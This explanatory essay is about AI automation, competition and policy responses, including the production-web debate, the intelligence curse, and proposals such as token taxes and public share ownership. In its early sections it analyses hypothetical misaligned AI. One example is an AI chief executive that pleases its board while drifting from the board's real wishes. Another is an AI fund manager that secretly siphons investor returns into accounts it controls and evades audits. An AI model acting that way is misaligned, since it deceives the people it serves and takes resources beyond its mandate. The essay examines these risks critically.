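He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board if the companies were heading for disaster. It could explain the danger and help people negotiate a way out. If food or oxygen ran short, AI systems that served people would work as hard to secure those supplies as other systems worked to secure electricity.

Critch replied that the board might give up its control. At first the AI chief executive would meet the board regularly to check that it was still doing what the board wanted. These meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell the AI to hold fewer, even after being warned that the AI's decisions would then match its wishes less closely. Every board would prefer all companies to slow down, but a company that did so alone would lose out to the others. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps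 its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment.

They disagree partly about words, since both think this company would be dangerous. It matters more how much it would cost to keep an AI doing what its owners want. Suppose two companies started at the same size, and one held regular meetings and grew by 10% a year while the other held none and grew by 12%. The second would be only 20% larger after ten years, and about two and a half times as large after 50. The careful company would have time to persuade others or support a law. But if it sold the same product as its rivals, and meetings raised its costs from $30 to $33 a chair, it could lose every customer when the market price was $31.

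Christiano thinks keeping human values would cost very little. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and someone else reinvests 95%. He estimates that the second person's share of the world's wealth would halve by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction reinvested, the share would fall by only about a third. Either way, the person would be thousands of times richer than before and could easily afford food and clean air. Critch accepts that supporting people would cost little in the long run. He is more worried about the early years, when companies and countries might gain an advantage by ignoring human values before anyone had agreed to stop them.

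Another participant in the debate doubted that governments would let this happen, because honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the largest countries that everyone, including them, was going to die. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion of the world's output of about $130 trillion, and China produced more than $14 trillion. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown and afford it, just as they have so far avoided nuclear war. This argument is weaker if AI lets small companies or countries match the great powers before those powers act. Critch also thought countries might drift into danger through changes too small to prompt a meeting of leaders. He put the chance of human extinction this century from such a race between cultures at 10% or more.

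Christiano seems right that the production web, as Critch wrote it, includes an alignment failure. Critch says that the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training, which is hard to reconcile with AI that serves the companies' shareholders. But even an AI chief executive aligned with shareholders would have no obligation to warn or feed people who owned no shares, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

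### When would AI goals matter?

Competition has the strongest influence over how a company makes things. An AI managing a company that sells ordinary chairs against many rivals would have to use the cheapest method, whatever its goals. The company's owner has more freedom. She can sell her shares if she dislikes the company's methods, or keep them and spend the dividends on handmade furniture or give the money away. Her spending then affects what other companies can profitably make.

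This freedom could disappear in an arms race. Although Beth can live well with a tenth of her sister's wealth, a country with a tenth of its enemy's robots might not survive. Christiano himself saw war and insecure property as the most obvious ways for competition to cause harm. AI that faithfully served each government might just speed up the race.

Alexander raised another objection to the incentive view, against his own scenario, that all profit ultimately comes from human demand. This is true as long as people own the companies and can spend what they earn. Competition then makes companies better at supplying what people with money want, so the greater danger is that most people have no money. Profit no longer has to come from human demand once AI systems control a lot of property and buy from each other.

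An AI's goals could then matter a great deal, and competition could help it reach that position. Critch quotes a summary of this danger from the research group AI Impacts: "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Suppose Bob's human fund manager earns him 10% a year. An AI earns 12% but secretly diverts one percentage point into accounts it controls, so Bob gets 11%. After 50 years, each $1 million Bob invested has grown to $185 million, compared with $117 million under the human manager. The AI controls another $104 million, or 36% of the total. If this continues, it controls more than half after 78 years.

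Competition explains why Bob hires the AI and why investors who insist on human managers fall behind him, but not what the AI does with its $104 million. The AI might buy more computers, fund medical research or do something that nobody would choose. As its wealth grew, more of the economy would produce whatever it bought.

Bob would do much better with an equally skilled but honest AI, which would leave him with $289 million, so he has a strong reason to pay for audits that could tell the two systems apart. If the audits work, competition favours the honest AI. If they don't, Bob sees only that his AI beats the human manager, and he has no reason to replace it.

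## Could a society choose to keep human labour central?

A company that refuses to automate can lose its customers to rivals, but a government can impose the same rule on every company in the country. Governments already do this with child labour, which some firms would find profitable if it were legal. Whether they could do the same with AI labour depends on how much a country would lose by restricting it, and on whether its government would still want to protect workers once it no longer needed their taxes.

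Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that societies have no real choice. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the bottom. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments in which AI systems practise work, so it profits if customers accept this argument.

### The case for inevitability

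Inventions tend to arrive soon after they become possible, whoever is working on them. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If one inventor had refused to continue, another would soon have produced the same invention.

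Civilisations that had no contact with each other also developed similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for over 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

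They also think that no society can refuse a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. The United States nearly gave up nuclear power, but coal and gas could do the same job at a similar price. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so many countries built them. Smugglers took British machine designs abroad in the early nineteenth century despite an export ban, and American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Human cloning is the hardest case for this view, because countries have held back from it. They reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about a generation.

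AI labour would offer an advantage much sooner. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect any country that does without such machines to fall far behind.

### What a society can still decide

History is good evidence that somebody will invent a useful technology, but weaker evidence about when people will use it, in what form, and who will own it. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia around 3200 BC and in Mesoamerica more than 2,000 years later. The Inca governed millions of people without writing and kept records on knotted strings.

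Nuclear weapons are a better test because they had no substitute. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although several others could easily build them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. Treaties, threats and alliances have greatly affected who owns the weapons, although governments couldn't prevent them from existing. But some of the countries that held back had American protection, which partly substituted for a bomb of their own.

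Societies have even more influence over the form a technology takes when several versions work about equally well. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* gives the example of household refrigerators, which could have burned natural gas. They run on electricity because of the power industry's influence over consumers.

*Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize by Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, defends "differential" development, which means speeding up some technologies relative to others. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology they can't prevent. A delay of 30 years would last for most of a working life and give a country time to settle who should own the machines.

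Delaying automation would have drawbacks even for a country with no rivals. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. If they are right, delaying it to preserve jobs would mean that some people die before a cure arrives.

### A country that holds back

The economic cost of refusing AI depends on how much AI can do. In the scenarios for 2030 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues, AI adds 1.6% to American GDP if progress is modest and 32% if it is extreme. A country could give up 1.6% without much difficulty, but few voters would willingly give up 32%.

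Imports would make it harder for a country to keep human labour central. Suppose a country bans AI from its chair factories. Its carpenters make chairs for $80, while foreign factories sell them for $31. Unless the government also restricts imports, customers buy foreign chairs and the carpenters lose their jobs anyway. A country has more freedom to keep people doing work that has to be done locally, such as nursing, and making the decisions in its own courts and ministries, provided it pays for them.

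A country might accept being poorer than a rival but not being at its mercy. In the table, a country that limits AI labour starts level with a rival and grows by 2% a year. The rival always spends 3% of its GDP on its armed forces.

| Rival's yearly growth | Size of rival's economy relative to the country's after 10 years | After 25 years | Share of GDP the country needs to match the rival's military spending after 25 years |
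|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 6% |
| 15% | 3.3 times | 20 times | 60% |

The country could keep up with the slower rival for a generation by spending about as large a share of GDP on its military as the United States did in the mid-1980s, but it couldn't keep up with the faster one. Many small countries live safely beside large ones without matching their budgets, though they often rely on allies or on a larger power's restraint.

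RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes 26 tabletop games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and researchers struggled with this problem. A game typically gave 10 to 16 players two hours to respond to a crisis caused by AGI. Players worried that adopting AI faster to keep pace with China could worsen instability in America, while slowing down could weaken its economic and geopolitical position, and they found no easy answer. The games started from a crisis, so they can't show how likely one is, but they suggest that experienced people have no ready plan for it.

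Countries that don't build leading AI systems may have less choice. In the podcast episode *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, argues that most of these countries will by default bear AI's risks and receive few of its benefits. If a dominant power then wanted their land or a military base, they would have little economic leverage to refuse.

### What would an agreement have to cover?

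If the leading AI powers limited AI labour together, none would fall behind the others. They would have to agree on whether to limit compute, the kinds of work AI may do, or how fast companies replace people. They would also need rules for imports, because otherwise companies could move production to a country outside the agreement. Military use would need rules too, because each government would fear that the others were secretly building AI-run forces.

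A cap on compute would probably be the easiest limit to check. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors could compare their sales with the number of chips they count in data centres. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes, so it is hard to hide. But a fixed cap would allow more AI labour as AI became more efficient. If each year's models needed a third as much compute as the previous year's for the same work, the cap would allow 243 times as much AI labour after five years.

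Checking what the chips were doing would be much harder. The same data centre can search for new drugs in the morning and do company accounts in the afternoon. To enforce a limit on AI accounting, inspectors might need to read the centre's records and compare companies' output with their payrolls. Companies would regard much of this information as secret, and a government that wanted to cheat could help them falsify it.

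Past agreements give some reason for caution. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. American and Soviet inspectors later checked the destruction of each other's missiles, but chips have more peaceful uses than missiles. RAND recommends a less ambitious kind of cooperation, on AI taxes and trade measures, so that companies can't escape one country's rules by moving to another. This cooperation could also be fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, and in 2025 the United States persuaded the other G7 countries to support an exemption for American ones.

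### The intelligence curse

A government could also lose interest in human labour for domestic reasons. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI with income from oil. Some states that live on oil neglect their people because the money arrives whether or not citizens are healthy and educated. Drago and Laine expect a state that lived on AI income to do the same, much as Kulveit and colleagues do.

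Suppose schooling costs the state $50,000 per child and raises the child's lifetime earnings by $300,000, and the state collects 30% of that, or $90,000, in tax. Even a ruler who cared only about money would build schools. If AI did all the work, schooling would raise nobody's earnings, and the same ruler would save $50,000 per child by closing them. Citizens would also find it harder to object, since work is most people's "primary bargaining chip", as TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* puts it.

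Oil wealth has benefited residents far more in some places than in others. Equatorial Guinea has earned a great deal from oil since the 1990s, yet most of its people remain poor. Norway found its oil in 1969, when it was already a democracy with an effective tax system, and it uses the money for public services. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. The dividend is popular but not secure, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget.

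Political scientists disagree about how general the resource curse is. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Many oil states may have been badly governed before they found oil.

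Today's democracies would enter an AI economy with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's, which is encouraging. But Norway still needs its people to work and still taxes their wages. Its example shows that good institutions can survive a large oil income, but not that they would survive if nobody's labour were needed.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht thinks existing institutions would cope well at first and then slowly decay. People support welfare partly because most of them work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. If a few owners ran the economy and everyone else lived on payments, the owners might come to see the rest as freeloaders. By the time the owners cut the payments, people could no longer strike to restore them. He points out that the United States cut its foreign aid even though it cost little and did a lot of good.

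Foreign aid is a weak comparison, because its recipients can't vote in American elections. Trammell and Ho (2026) are more optimistic in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. They point out that developed countries support disabled and destitute people as well as pensioners, and that this support need not end. Leicht's caution makes sense even if the optimists are probably right, because a slow decline would give little warning and might be impossible to reverse.

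### Can governments steer AI towards helping workers?

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argues that researchers, companies and governments put too much effort into AI that imitates people. A machine that imitates a worker can replace her, whereas one that does what people can't do may make her work more valuable. The trap is that workers who lose economic power may also lose the political power to change course.

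*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) calls a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. The paper distinguishes technologies that make labour more productive, make capital more productive, automate tasks, level out differences in expertise, or create new tasks, and it singles out the last kind. The others can easily hurt somebody. For example, a tool that lets a beginner draw as well as an experienced designer helps the beginner but lowers the price of the designer's skill.

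Barnett and colleagues think AI that helps workers will be only a stage, because a machine that needs no person will eventually be far more competitive. If they are right, steering would cost more as AI improved. In the earlier example of an $80 task, a worker with an AI tool could do it for $43, while AI with human checking cost $30, so a subsidy of $13 per task would keep the worker competitive. If cheaper attempts and checks brought the AI's cost down to $8, the subsidy would have to rise to $35. Steering is therefore most promising while the two methods cost about the same, when companies' choices could still affect which tools exist later.

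Leicht also wants governments to support tools that help workers, but he doubts that governments could turn research away from full automation if full automation were much more efficient. He suggests incentives for human jobs in areas where AI is still weak, and rules that require a person only where the person adds something.

Leicht and Ball, in *Betting on Humans*, warn against bans on automating existing jobs, compulsory reviews before layoffs and guaranteed jobs. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others finding that strict job protection reduces innovation and makes it harder for new firms to start. This objection is strong if AI creates better jobs for people to move to, but weaker under full automation, when there might be few such jobs anyway.

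### Taxes, shares and limits on speed

The economists who want governments to prepare don't agree on which policies they should adopt. The Decoder notes that "We Must Act Now", the open letter Acemoglu signed in July 2026, proposes no specific policies.

*Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on each use of an AI model, which the seller would add at the point of sale. Such a tax could raise revenue, but it would have to be very large to save many jobs. In the $80 example, a worker costs $80 per finished task and AI costs $30, of which $10 pays for the AI's attempts and $20 for checking. The tax would have to add $50 before the worker was as cheap, which is five times the $10 price of the AI itself. At that rate firms would have little reason to use AI for the task, so the tax would raise almost nothing from it.

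Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, proposes an "AI Dividend" for Americans, funded by a token tax and government stakes in leading AI companies. The payments would start automatically if economic conditions met set triggers. In Semafor's *Debatable*, Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of the federal budget. This is a strong objection to starting payments now, but a weaker one to payments that begin only after AI has raised output a lot, provided the government can tax the gains.

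The Google DeepMind paper *Economic Policy for AGI* compares 24 policies and favours a negative income tax supported by targeted industrial policy. Under a negative income tax, the government tops up low incomes and gradually withdraws the payment as people earn more. If it guaranteed $20,000 a year and withdrew 50 cents for each dollar earned, a carpenter who earned $10,000 would receive another $15,000, for a total of $25,000. She could then keep working at a wage she couldn't live on, though her work would be no more valuable than before. The comparison relied on an automated system of several agents, so its ranking depends on how well that system judged policies that no country has tried under AGI.

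Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*. They judge each policy by its effect on people's welfare and democratic power, how feasible it is, and whether it would last across different scenarios. These criteria can conflict. For example, governments could expand unemployment benefits quickly because the offices and rules already exist, but bigger benefits wouldn't give people a say over the companies that own the machines.

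Trammell and Ho compare ways of sharing income by how much say each gives people over companies. A basic income gives people cash, but they can control companies only through the politicians they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state also votes as a shareholder and keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. People who own shares directly can vote and collect dividends without relying on the state. In the extreme version, each citizen would own some equipment with a "kill switch". Citizens could then stop production, as workers do in a strike, though the switches would be dangerous in critical infrastructure.

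Some company owners have begun to offer shares voluntarily. According to Mint's *Safety net cue*, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", and Elon Musk said he would give every American child one share in SpaceX. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* doubts that such generosity can work, because the people affected usually have to extract a social contract from the powerful. By that reasoning, people should press for ownership while companies still need their work.

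Owning shares could keep people in control of an economy that no longer needed their labour. To keep their labour central for longer, a government would have to slow automation. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests giving firms incentives to manage displacement gradually if AI becomes a general substitute for human work. Suppose an occupation's workers are spread evenly over 40-year careers. If firms stopped hiring but laid nobody off, half of the jobs would disappear in 20 years through retirement alone. This would protect current workers, but not young people who had hoped to join the occupation.

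American law already slows mass layoffs a little. Employers with at least 100 workers generally have to give 60 days' notice, whether or not AI is the reason. Other laws reserve particular tasks for people. A California law that took effect in January 2025 requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people, such as refusing a loan, though it allows exceptions. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, though therapists there can still use it for scheduling and billing.
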